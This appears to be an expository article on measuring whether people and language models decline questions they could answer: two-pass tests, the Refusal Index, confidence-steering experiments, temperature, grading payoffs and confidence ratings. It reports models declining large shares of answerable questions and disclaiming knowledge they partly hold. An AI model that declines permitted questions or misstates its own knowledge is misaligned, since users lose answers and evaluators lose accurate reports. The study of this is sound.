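Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith studied the effect of permission to decline in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (1996). They pointed out that memory researchers usually compared recall tests that people could leave partly blank with recognition tests that they had to complete, so the tests differed in both question format and permission to decline. In their own experiment, some people got open questions and others got multiple-choice questions. Everyone first answered every question and rated how likely each answer was to be right. They then took the same test again and could leave questions blank, earning money for right answers and losing it for wrong ones. The penalty equalled the reward for some people and was ten times as large for others.

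People mostly volunteered the answers they had rated as likely to be right. Those who faced the larger penalty volunteered fewer answers, but a higher proportion were correct. In Koriat and Goldsmith's explanation, a person finds their best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is right (*monitoring*), and gives it if that probability is above some standard (*control*). People with the same knowledge can therefore decline different questions because they differ in how accurately they judge their own answers or in the standards they set.

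How much the options help depends on which wrong answers they include. Bullock and Rader (2021), in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, collected surveys that had asked Americans to name the chief justice, John Roberts. In 2012, 34% picked him in a survey whose wrong options included a former chief justice and a sitting justice. In another survey that year, 69% picked him from a list in which two of the three wrong options had never served on the court. The surveys also differed in other ways, such as whether people answered by phone or online, so Bullock and Rader ran an experiment.

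One study gave 1,961 American adults each question in a form chosen at random from five. The question was either open or came with three or five options, and the wrong options were either easy or difficult to tell from the right answer. The versions with options also offered "don't know". Compared with the open question, five difficult options raised the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points, and three easy ones raised it by 35. Some of the larger gain is probably lucky guessing, since a random pick from three options is right a third of the time. But nobody had to answer, so switching from recall to recognition can make people seem to have withheld a lot of knowledge even when they aren't pressed to respond.

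The cleanest way to test a language model's willingness to answer is to show it the same options with and without permission to decline. Comparing free and forced recall also works, though the chance level for an open question is hard to calculate. Each comparison needs its own set of declined questions, because a model that cannot name a town in answer to an open question may willingly pick it from a list.

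### Best guesses after "don't know"

Political scientists have argued over whether survey respondents who say "don't know" know more than they report. Jeffery Mondak and his colleagues claimed that many do. In their view, some people are more inclined to guess than others, partly because of personality, and cautious people with partial knowledge choose "don't know" when the survey offers it. They argued that this makes the public look less informed than it is and distorts comparisons between groups. Mondak recommended questions whose answer options do not explicitly include "don't know", as in educational testing.

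Willingness to guess can affect scores even when people have no hidden knowledge. Suppose two people each know the answers to 4 of 10 four-option questions. One guesses the rest and scores 5.5 on average, while the other says "don't know" to them and scores 4. The 1.5-point difference comes only from willingness to guess. Making both people answer removes the unfairness but also raises their average scores above the number of answers they know. In its surveys of science knowledge, Pew Research Center asked for best guesses without offering "don't know", but it mentions an analysis suggesting that discouraging guesses may measure understanding better.

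In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) asked people who had chosen "don't know" to give their best guess. Their guesses were statistically no better than chance. This is close to a two-pass test with the same options in both passes, but the second request came in the same interview, so people could have felt pressured to give any answer at all.

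Robert Luskin and John Bullock (2011) used two national survey experiments to test whether discouraging "don't know" answers would reveal more knowledge. According to the blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), they found that it raised measured knowledge only slightly on open questions and "spuriously" on questions with options. The extra correct answers on questions with options were mostly what lucky guessing would produce, like the 40 that guessing adds to the botanist score. They advised anyone looking for "large caches of hidden knowledge" to look elsewhere.

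Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated this research on three online platforms. Respondents to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and to Google Surveys did not seem to be hiding knowledge, which matches what Luskin and Bullock found in live interviews. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, did hide some. Brown and Pope think this is because the workers are used to attention checks and other quality controls and have learned to avoid mistakes. If they are right, whether people who say "don't know" are hiding knowledge depends partly on what has happened to them when they were wrong. A model trained with penalties for wrong answers might resemble the Mechanical Turk workers more than the people in the live interviews, so the survey results are a poor basis for assuming that a model's disclaimers are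 accurate.

If "don't know" reflects partial knowledge, the people who say it should know less than those who answer correctly but more than those who answer wrongly. Jessee (2015), in *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, tested this with a statistical model that estimates each person's overall knowledge from their responses and treats right, wrong and "don't know" as three separate outcomes. He found that "don't know" went with less knowledge than a wrong answer did. This held for people with high and low scores on each of five common personality measures, which contradicts the claim that the meaning of "don't know" varies strongly with personality. But the model estimates general political knowledge, and a person who knows little about politics could still do better than chance on the questions they decline, so this result doesn't replace a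 forced-answer test.

These studies also don't show that "don't know" never conceals knowledge. Cor and Sood cite research suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still choose "don't know" when a question has options. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people know a fact and 18 of them (3%) say they don't, along with 182 people who really don't know. Then 9% of the 200 people who say "don't know" actually know the answer. If they all had to choose between two options, about 109 of them (54.5%) would be right. A one-sided test at the 5% level would fail to distinguish this from chance about 70% of the time. A result at chance in a survey of this size would therefore count against widespread hidden knowledge but not against this small amount.

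*"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) compared questions instead of people. Across 161 questions from 11 surveys, the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in average confidence among those who answered. This would be expected if most people compare their confidence with some standard and decline when it falls short. The result does not show how accurate the declined answers would have been.

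### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues applied the two-pass test to language models to see whether they decline the questions they are likely to get wrong. Their *Refusal Index* is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of declining and its probability of being wrong. A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and about 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the index measures monitoring, while the refusal rate also depends on control.

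To save money, Pan and colleagues ran the forced pass only on questions the model had declined. They took right and wrong answers to the other questions from the first pass, and counted any refusal in the forced pass as wrong. The botanist test gives this 2×2 table:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Declined in first pass | 96 | 64 |
| Answered in first pass | 34 | 206 |

A single run shows only whether the model declined each question, so the two probabilities have to be inferred. The method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly the model tends to decline it and one for how difficult it is. Both scores have a normal distribution across questions, and their correlation is ρ. The model declines if the first score is above one threshold and is wrong if the second is above another. The overall rates of refusal (40%) and error (32.5%) fix the two thresholds.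 If refusals were unrelated to errors, 32.5% of the 160 declined questions, or 52, would be wrong. The actual number is 96, and the value of ρ that best explains this is about 0.70. The last step converts it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

This gives about 0.68. Pan and colleagues compared their estimates with those from a method that takes more computation, in which they asked each question 100 times and counted the refusals. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 85% across models.

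The study tested 16 models on five sets of questions. The main one was SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each. Another came from Wikipedia, and the other three gave the model a passage that lacked the answer, contradicted itself or supported a falsehood. On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Accuracy did not predict the index well. GPT-4.1 answered 34% of all the questions correctly, among the highest scores, but its index was only 0.28. The printed index for Gemma-3-12B is 0.25, which lies outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

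Changing the wording of the permission affected the index less than the refusal rate. Across the four wordings, the standard deviation of the refusal rate was on average 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. This suggests that telling a model to be more careful mainly changes its standard for answering and does little to improve its choice of questions to decline. But the comparison covers only five models, and the figure for Gemma-3-12B was 23%. The index also ranked models less consistently than plain accuracy across different tests and wordings, though it was more consistent once Pan and colleagues removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate.

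Researchers who skip the forced pass on answered questions lose the check in the botanist example. Pan and colleagues report that when a model answered a question under two different sets of instructions, it was right both times or wrong both times in over 90% of cases. This consistency is less reassuring when accuracy is low. A model that is right 10% of the time would have matching results on 82% of questions even if its two attempts were unrelated, because it would usually be wrong both times.

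The index also does not test whether the model scores above chance on the questions it declined. The botanist model has a fairly high index of 0.68 and clear residual competence. If it had got only 40 of its 160 declined questions right, as a guesser would, its index would be about 0.81. Residual competence lowers the index in this example, but no fixed value corresponds to guessing, because the index also depends on how well the model does on the questions it answers.

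In the published results, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the SimpleQA questions and got 58% of the rest right, while Claude 3.5 Haiku declined 93% and got 37% of the rest right. Working backwards from these figures and the models' shared index of 0.52 suggests that Sonnet got roughly 20% of its declined questions right when forced to answer, and Haiku about 7%. SimpleQA questions aren't multiple choice, so blind guesses would seldom be right. The two models were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline, but Sonnet knew the answers to considerably more of the questions it declined.

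### Selecting questions after the fact

A set of declined questions can be misleading because the tester selects it using the model's own variable behaviour. *Regressive Research* (Shanks, 2017) describes this problem in studies of unconscious perception, where researchers often test how aware people are of a stimulus and then study only those who seem unaware. Suppose 100 people can all detect a stimulus with 55% accuracy, and each completes 40 trials of a two-option task. About 32 of them will score 50% or less by chance. If researchers class these 32 as unaware and retest them, they will average about 55%, like everyone else. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of a group selected for extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. Any effect of the stimulus on these people may come from awareness that the first test missed.

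Declined questions can regress in the same way. Suppose a model takes 1,000 four-option questions. It knows the answers to 500 but declines each of them 10% of the time. It has no idea about the other 500 and declines each of them 70% of the time. In a single permission pass, it will decline about 50 questions that it knows and 350 that it doesn't. Its forced score on these 400 questions will be about 34%, well above the 25% expected by chance. The tester might conclude that the model consistently denies knowing things it knows, although it answers those 50 questions nine times out of ten when allowed to decline.

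An independent selection run avoids the mistake. The tester uses one permission pass only to choose the questions, then runs a new permission pass and a forced pass on the chosen set. In this example, the model would decline only about 250 of the 400 questions (62%) in the new permission pass. The tester can then report that the model declines these questions 62% of the time and gets 34% of them right when forced, rather than treating them as questions it always declines. A stricter selection could keep only the questions that the model declines in three separate selection runs. About 172 would remain, nearly all of them unknown to the model, and the forced score would be about 25%. If the score stays well above chance as the selection gets stricter, occasional slips are a less likely explanation.

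Selecting questions based on the forced answers is more dangerous. Suppose a model guesses on 20 topics with 50 four-option questions each. Its best topic will score about 36% on average by luck alone, and a tester who noticed only that topic might think they had found hidden knowledge. Asking the same questions again may not expose the error, because a model that leans towards an answer for no good reason may choose it every time, so the tester needs new questions on the same topic. A simple precaution is to divide the questions in half before starting, use one half to choose the topics, the wording and the definition of a disclaimer, and calculate the final score only on the other half.

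## What makes a language model decline to answer

A two-pass test shows how well a model does on the questions it declined, but not why it declined them. The model may have had little evidence for any answer, or it may have had a strict criterion for answering. To tell these apart, a tester needs a proxy for the model's evidence and must know what changes the criterion.

### Measures of evidence

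The probability that a model assigns to its answer may affect whether it declines. The raw probabilities are often too high, so researchers correct them by *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They choose the constant so that, on a separate set of questions, answers with a probability of 70%, for example, are right about 70% of the time.

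If a model writes its answer in words, the probability it gives that answer also depends on how natural the wording is. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the probabilities that three small models gave to right and wrong answers. When the wrong answers were the models' own mistakes, the right answers were usually no more probable. The right answers were clearly more probable only when the wrong answers were picked at random, and some of those may have been easy to reject because they didn't fit the question.

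The tester can also ask the model how confident it is or examine its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the question. These measures may disagree with each other or with the answer probability.

### The same questions with an option to decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied which of these measures predict whether a model declines to answer. They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, added four answer options to each, and put them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions. These are all older models that don't reason at length before answering, and the paper leaves open whether the findings apply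 to models that do.

In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen option, then showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Phase 2 used the same questions with a fifth option, which the models were told to choose if no answer was clearly correct. Although every question had a correct answer, the researchers warned in the prompt that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

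GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in Phase 1. In Phase 2, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. The lower its confidence in an answer in Phase 1, measured as a calibrated probability, the more likely it was to decline that question in Phase 2. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence made GPT-4o about 12 points less likely to decline.

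GPT-4o's *implicit threshold*, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or decline, was estimated at 77%. This figure is less certain than it looks because the published coefficients for a statistical model with confidence as the only predictor would put the threshold at about 56%. GPT-4o also did not apply a sharp cutoff. If it had answered only when its calibrated confidence was above 77%, more than 77% of its answers should have been right, but only 69% were.

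In all four models, stated confidence also helped to predict declining, even when the analysis already included the answer probability. But it was a poor guide to accuracy. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, the right one has the higher answer probability about 75% of the time, but the higher stated confidence only about 55% of the time (counting ties as half). GPT-4o's decision to decline therefore depended partly on a self-assessment that had little to do with whether it was right.

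Kumaran and colleagues also examined Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1. These predicted which questions Gemma would decline in Phase 2 better than its answer probability and stated confidence did together. The extra information did not seem to be about the right answer, because a simple statistical model trained on the activations separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones no better than the answer probability did. This is some evidence against the idea that Gemma had knowledge its answers did not use, although a more complex analysis might find such knowledge.

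### GPT-4o's score on the questions it declined

The totals from the first two phases also give an estimate of residual competence, meaning accuracy on the questions the model declined. In Phase 1, GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 questions and got 637 right. In Phase 2, it could decline, and it got 300 right and 134 wrong and declined 566. If the 434 questions it answered in Phase 2 also produced 300 right answers in Phase 1, then the other 337 right answers in Phase 1 came from the 566 declined questions, an accuracy of 59.5%. This estimate was calculated from the published totals, not measured directly.

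The true score could be lower if GPT-4o got some of those 134 questions right in Phase 1. At the extreme, it got all 434 right, which leaves 203 right answers among the declined questions (35.9%). But that would require many answers to change between the phases. GPT-4o's first choice remained its preferred option on 82% of all questions, and more often on the questions it answered, so at most about 78 of the 434 answers could have changed. Even if all of those changed from right to wrong, GPT-4o got at least 259 of the declined questions right, or 46%.

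The same arithmetic works for two of the other models:

| Model | Right when forced | Declined when allowed | Estimated score on declined questions | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 637 | 566 | 59.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 80B | 658 | 438 | 58.7% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 677 | 820 | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The table leaves out Gemma because its published Phase 2 percentages are inconsistent. DeepSeek's result is the clearest. It declined to answer 82% of the questions, but even on the least favourable assumption it had chosen the right option for three fifths of those it declined.

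These scores need a baseline higher than 25% because some of the wrong options are easy to rule out. Each question had one wrong option similar to the right answer, one dissimilar to it and one unrelated to the question. In the paper's example, the question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and Golden Gate. Golden Gate is not a person, so a guesser can rule it out and has a one-in-three chance. A guesser who also knows that Pauling died in 1994 has a one-in-two chance without knowing anything about the award.

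GPT-4o's extreme minimum of 35.9% is not significantly above 33%. Its more realistic minimum of 46% is significantly above 33%, but would not beat a guesser who could always rule out two options. GPT-4o's main estimate of 59.5% and DeepSeek's lowest possible score beat both baselines. Showing the models only the answer options for the questions they declined would show which baseline is closer to the effective chance level.

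It is also unclear whether choosing the fifth option meant "I don't know". A model that believed the warning might have chosen it to indicate that none of the four options was right, which would be a mistake about the question rather than an admission of ignorance. A cleaner test would tell the model that every question has one right answer and label the fifth option "I don't know".

If the estimate is roughly right, GPT-4o was not much more accurate on the questions it answered (69%) than on those it declined (59.5%). It declined 63% of the questions it got wrong in Phase 1, but also 53% of those it got right. A high criterion explains why it declined so many questions on which it had useful evidence. But a high criterion applied consistently to good evidence would have separated right answers from wrong ones better.

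### Steering a model towards answering

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether changing Gemma's confidence would change how often it declined. They used *activation steering*, which means altering a model's activations. They first chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, including 25 on which it gave its answer a much higher probability than the option to decline and 25 on which the difference was smaller. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first and treated the resulting direction as "more confident". They then added a small amount of this direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

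Gemma declined about 28% of these questions without steering. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed much less, from 59.2% at the low-confidence setting to 53.7% at the high-confidence setting. If steering did not change the answers it gave at both settings, Gemma must have been right on about 51% of the questions that it declined at the low-confidence setting but answered at the high-confidence one.

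Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. However, their measure of the shift included the probability of the option to decline, which they had also used to find the steering direction. Steering may therefore have made Gemma less likely to choose that option without making it more confident in any answer. In signal detection terms, it may have moved the criterion rather than the evidence. The researchers took the direction from Phase 2 to match the setting in which they applied it. A direction taken from Phase 1, where declining was impossible, would better separate the two explanations. The experiment still shows that a small internal change can greatly alter how often a model declines the same questions under the same prompt.

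### Telling a model how sure to be

In Phase 4, the prompt set the criterion explicitly. The model had to judge privately how likely its answer was to be right, answer if this was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, and their Phase 1 confidence still helped predict which questions they declined.

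The models did not follow the threshold exactly. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but according to the fitted model, it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. The corresponding threshold was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, which came closest to following the instruction. The offer of an oracle's help may have made declining more attractive. The models may also have based their decisions on something other than the calibrated probability, such as the less accurate self-assessment they state when asked.

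The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the threshold it stated. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one with which Gemma always declined at a threshold of 100%. Gemma could therefore respond to a stated threshold, but this doesn't show that it usually would.

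### Why temperature is not a criterion

A tester might hope to move the criterion with the *temperature* setting, which controls how random a model's output is. This is a different use of temperature from the scaling that calibrates confidence, but the mathematics is the same. If z is the model's score for a possible next token, its probability at temperature T is

p = exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

where the sum covers all possible tokens. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the model's favourite, and a high one spreads it out.

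Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model given a two-option question declines 60% of the time, answers correctly 30% of the time and answers wrongly 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it would decline 78% of the time, and 90% of its answers would be right. At 2, it would decline 47% of the time, and only 63% of its answers would be right. In this example, raising the temperature makes the model decline less and weakens its preference for the right answer over the wrong one, whereas a more lenient criterion would only make it decline less.

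Cacioli tested whether temperature acts as a criterion by running two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 8,000 open questions at seven temperatures. The models had no explicit option to decline. Cacioli measured how well the probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones, and how high that probability had to be for the answer to count as confident. If temperature were only a criterion, changing it would affect the second measure but not the first.

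Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion, but it also increased the area under the ROC curve by between 0.07 and 0.15. Accuracy fell at the same time (from 59% to 34% for the base version of Llama 3 on one set of questions), so the increase did not mean that the models knew more. The separation probably improved because a high temperature makes a model produce more improbable answers, which are mostly wrong and easy to recognise as wrong. Changing the temperature can thus alter the answer being classified, whereas changing the payoffs in a perception experiment does not alter the stimulus.

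The same data hint at the effect of training because they include two versions of Llama 3, one trained only to predict text (the base version) and one trained further to follow instructions. Their sensitivity, measured by d_a, was similar (1.45 and 1.39), but their criteria differed by about half a standard deviation. Cacioli concludes that the further training mainly changed how the model responds. But the area under the ROC curve was lower after that training (0.77 compared with 0.84), so by this measure the training also reduced sensitivity.

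When a prompt told the models to be cautious, the two instruction-trained models refused about one question in ten, but their criteria hardly moved and their sensitivity fell slightly. The prompt therefore did not change only the criterion either. These results come from three small models that are now old, and a human check found that the automatic scoring had missed 30% of the right answers. But the argument that temperature changes the answer itself applies to any model that samples its output.

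### Grading and guessing

The way developers grade models may help explain why some rarely decline to answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a model with a probability p of being right gains p points on average by answering and nothing by declining, so it scores best by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such grading discourages models from admitting uncertainty and so contributes to confident false answers.

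Other payoffs make declining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns a points, a wrong answer costs b and declining earns g. Answering is worth pa − (1 − p)b on average, which is more than g if

p > (g + b)/(a + b)

If a grader gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. If declining earns 0.4 points instead, the threshold rises to 70%. A grader can set a threshold of t by giving nothing for declining and one point for a right answer, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

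Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested what happens when the prompt states such payoffs. The payoffs were only words in the prompt, and the researchers did not train the models on them. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 open questions, many of them about obscure facts. A model that said "I don't know" then had to add its best guess in the same reply. The models included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Gemini model, from March 2026, is newer than any in the other two studies. (The appendix gives the identifier of GPT-5.5 for the model that the paper calls GPT-5 mini, so there is some doubt about which one they tested.)

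The table shows GPT-5 mini's results under four prompts. The first three also asked for a confidence rating. The third added five general principles to the second, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The second and last columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Prompt | Best guesses right on declined questions | Questions declined | Declined, of those it would get wrong | Declined, of those it would get right | d′ |
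|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if right, −1 if wrong | 11% | 15% | 25% | 4% | 1.1 |
| The same, and +0.4 for declining | 14% | 31% | 48% | 10% | 1.2 |
| The same, with five principles | 20% | 44% | 64% | 19% | 1.2 |
| Permission to say "I don't know", no payoffs | 36% | 71% | 88% | 53% | 1.1 |

To calculate d′, one can treat declining as a "yes" and the questions the model would get wrong as the ones with a signal. The fourth and fifth columns are then the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and d′ measures how well the model picks out its own likely errors. d′ hardly changes between the four prompts, so they lie close to a single ROC curve. The prompts mostly changed how readily GPT-5 mini declined and had little effect on how well it chose which questions to decline.

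Residual competence, however, changed a great deal. GPT-5 mini's best guesses were right on 11% of the questions it declined under the first prompt and 36% of those it declined under the last, although its accuracy over all the questions stayed between about 45% and 48%. A stricter criterion makes the model decline more of the questions on which it has some evidence, which raises its score on the declined questions. This score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a tester comparing two models should measure each at several levels of caution. The percentages also have no fixed chance level, because the questions were open-ended.

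Zong and colleagues use a different summary, the fourth column minus the fifth, and conclude that payoffs and principles make declining better targeted. For GPT-5 mini, a change in criterion alone can produce most of the improvement in this difference, because the difference is small when a model declines very rarely or very often. Gemini's results support their conclusion better. Gemini declined about 30% of the questions both with plain permission and with the third prompt, but its d′ was about 0.9 with plain permission and about 1.2 with the third prompt.

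GPT-5 mini didn't decide when to decline by maximising its expected score. With no penalty for wrong answers, raising the reward for declining from 0.2 to 0.8 should have raised the confidence it needed to answer from 20% to 80%, but the share of questions it answered fell only from 77% to 74%. With a 100-point penalty for wrong answers, it should have declined unless it was more than 99% sure, but it declined 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% when the penalty was 1 point.

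This limits the use of payoffs as a test of why a model declines. A model that keeps declining when wrong answers carry no penalty may not be using the stated payoffs, whereas a person who does so may have no idea of the answer. Plain wording can change how often a model declines much more than payoffs do, and its effect varies between models. Given only permission to say "I don't know", the small Llama 3 model declined 99.8% of the PopQA questions, although it got about 30% right when simply asked to answer.

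## Using confidence ratings to separate knowledge from lucky guesses

A system that says "I don't know" may have anything from a strong hunch to no idea at all, and it may answer a forced question correctly by luck. If it also rates its confidence in each forced answer, the tester can score the answers it labeled as guesses separately and check whether it was more confident when it was right.

### The guessing and zero-correlation criteria

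Zoltan Dienes, a psychologist who studies unconscious knowledge, uses two checks to find out whether people know that they know something. The *guessing criterion* applies to the answers people call guesses. If these answers are right more often than chance would predict, people have some knowledge they don't believe they have. The *zero-correlation criterion* applies to all the answers. If people do better than chance but are no more confident when right than when wrong, they have no insight into which answers they know.

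Suppose three models decline the same 160 four-option questions about botanists. When forced to answer, each gets 64 right, like the model in the two-pass test. Each calls 100 of its answers guesses and says it had some idea about the other 60:

| Model | Right, of 100 "guess" answers | Right, of 60 "some idea" answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 39 |
| B | 40 | 24 |
| C | 33 | 31 |

Model A scored exactly at chance on answers it rated as guesses and 65% on answers where it reported having some idea, so it meets neither criterion. It had partial knowledge about the 60 questions but required more confidence to answer when it could decline.

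Model B was right 40% of the time whichever rating it gave, so it appears to meet the zero-correlation criterion. It also meets the guessing criterion, because a pure guesser would get 40 or more of 100 questions right less than one time in a thousand. One would expect both results if knowledge guided its choices but not its reports.

The answers Model C called guesses were right 33% of the time, just significantly above chance (p = 0.045), so it meets the guessing criterion. It was right 52% of the time when it reported having some idea, and a gap that large would arise by luck only about 2% of the time. Its confidence ratings therefore partly tracked its knowledge, although it called some answers guesses when it had evidence for them.

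A single weak signal can produce a pattern like model C's. For example, an observer with d′ = 1 might choose between two labels and say "guess" whenever the evidence is within one unit of the neutral point. According to signal detection theory, this observer will call 62% of its answers guesses, and will be right on 61% of those and 82% of the rest. It meets the guessing criterion only because it uses the word "guess" for weak evidence. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy* mentions the same objection to experiments in which people remembered stimuli they had rated as unseen. If those people tended to under-report what they saw, they may have been remembering a faint conscious impression.

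The zero-correlation criterion is less vulnerable to this objection, because a cautious observer's ratings should still be higher for right answers. However, the tester must show that confidence and accuracy are unrelated. In *How Bayesian statistics are needed to determine whether mental states are unconscious*, Dienes (2015) writes that calling a mental state unconscious often means asserting that some measure is zero, and a non-significant result doesn't establish that. Model B's accuracy was identical at both ratings, but with so few questions, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 16 percentage points either way. Against the alternative that accuracy rises with confidence, probably by less than 40 points, the Bayes factor favours no relationship by less than 3 to 1.

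Occasional errors in the ratings can also mislead. If model C knew 11 of the 100 answers it called guesses and had no idea about the other 89, it would get about 33 right. Dienes, in *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?*, proposes allowing for such errors by testing whether awareness falls within a small range around zero, instead of whether it is exactly zero.

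### Scales for confidence and experience

Language models use numerical confidence scales unevenly. Dai and Wang (2026), in the preprint *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

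Such clustering can make a model seem to meet the zero-correlation criterion. A model that rates nearly everything 95 will show little relationship between confidence and accuracy, even if another way of asking would have revealed one. The tester should therefore check the spread of ratings first. Using an unusual scale is not a good way to prevent clustering. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 3 and 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside the range on 21% of the questions, and most of every model's ratings were still multiples of five.

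Perception researchers can ask about experience instead. The *Perceptual Awareness Scale* has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. Mazzi and colleagues used it with SL, the patient with complete damage to the left V1. When she judged whether easily distinguished stimuli in her blind field were vertical or horizontal, she reported a brief glimpse on 60.5% of trials and no experience on the rest. She was right 53% of the time after a glimpse and 55% of the time after no experience, neither significantly above chance. On the glimpse trials, she was apparently aware that something had appeared but not of its orientation.

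People with normal vision also rate visibility and confidence differently. In *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, people judging the tilt of faint patterns were sometimes confident of an answer without reporting that they had seen anything, but they hardly ever reported seeing something without being confident. Confidence ratings predicted accuracy better than visibility ratings did. Visibility ratings still rose with the pattern's contrast when people got the tilt wrong, so they seem to have reflected the strength of the stimulus more than knowledge of the answer.

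The nearest equivalent for a language model might be to ask how familiar the botanist is. A model could recognise the name without having any information about the birthplace, so a tester looking for residual competence should ask about confidence in the chosen town.

### Betting on answers

In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed that people should bet on their answers instead of rating their confidence. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review, describes bets of £1 or £2 placed after each decision. Under this method, people who beat chance but do not bet more on their right answers count as unaware that they are right. Its supporters argue that people find betting natural and that the prospect of winning money makes them use knowledge they would otherwise hold back.

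A bet also depends on a person's attitude to losing. If a right answer wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, the larger stake, £2, wins more on average whenever the probability of being right is above 50%. In a two-option task, even slight evidence raises that probability above 50%, so a person who only wanted to maximise their winnings would always bet £2, and their bets wouldn't show which answers they trusted.

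Most people dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, the larger bet is attractive only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Someone who is 60% sure will therefore choose the smaller bet of £1 and may look unaware of their knowledge.

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, varied wager size and stimulus visibility independently. Wager size mostly affected the criterion for betting high. But with barely visible stimuli, it also reduced how efficiently people bet, so they could appear less aware of the same stimulus. This is a serious problem because tests for unconscious perception typically use barely visible stimuli.

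Instructions can partly counter loss aversion. *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence* told people that they could always bet high but should avoid always betting low, and encouraged them to bet high even on a vague hunch.

Even-money bets don't suit four-option questions, because a model that is 40% sure should bet low even though its hunch is much better than chance. If a right answer wins three times the stake, the model should bet high whenever it is more than 25% sure. But Zong and colleagues found that stated payoffs had little influence on whether GPT-5 mini declined to answer, so a language model's bet may be just another confidence rating.

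### Choosing which decision to trust

Another way to reduce the effect of caution is to make people compare two of their own decisions. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, showed people two intervals on each trial. In one, a tilted patch of stripes appeared for about a thirtieth of a second between visual masks. The other had the same masks but no patch. For each interval, people had to say whether a patch tilted left or right, and they had to bet on one of their two answers. Their answer for the interval without a patch could only be a guess. If their answer for the real patch had felt no different from that guess, they would have bet on each answer half the time.

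Nine people completed 2,600 trials each, with patches ranging from almost invisible to fairly clear. At first, Peters and Lau told them that both intervals contained a patch. Three of them then repeated the experiment knowing that one interval was blank and receiving feedback on their bets. The results were very similar.

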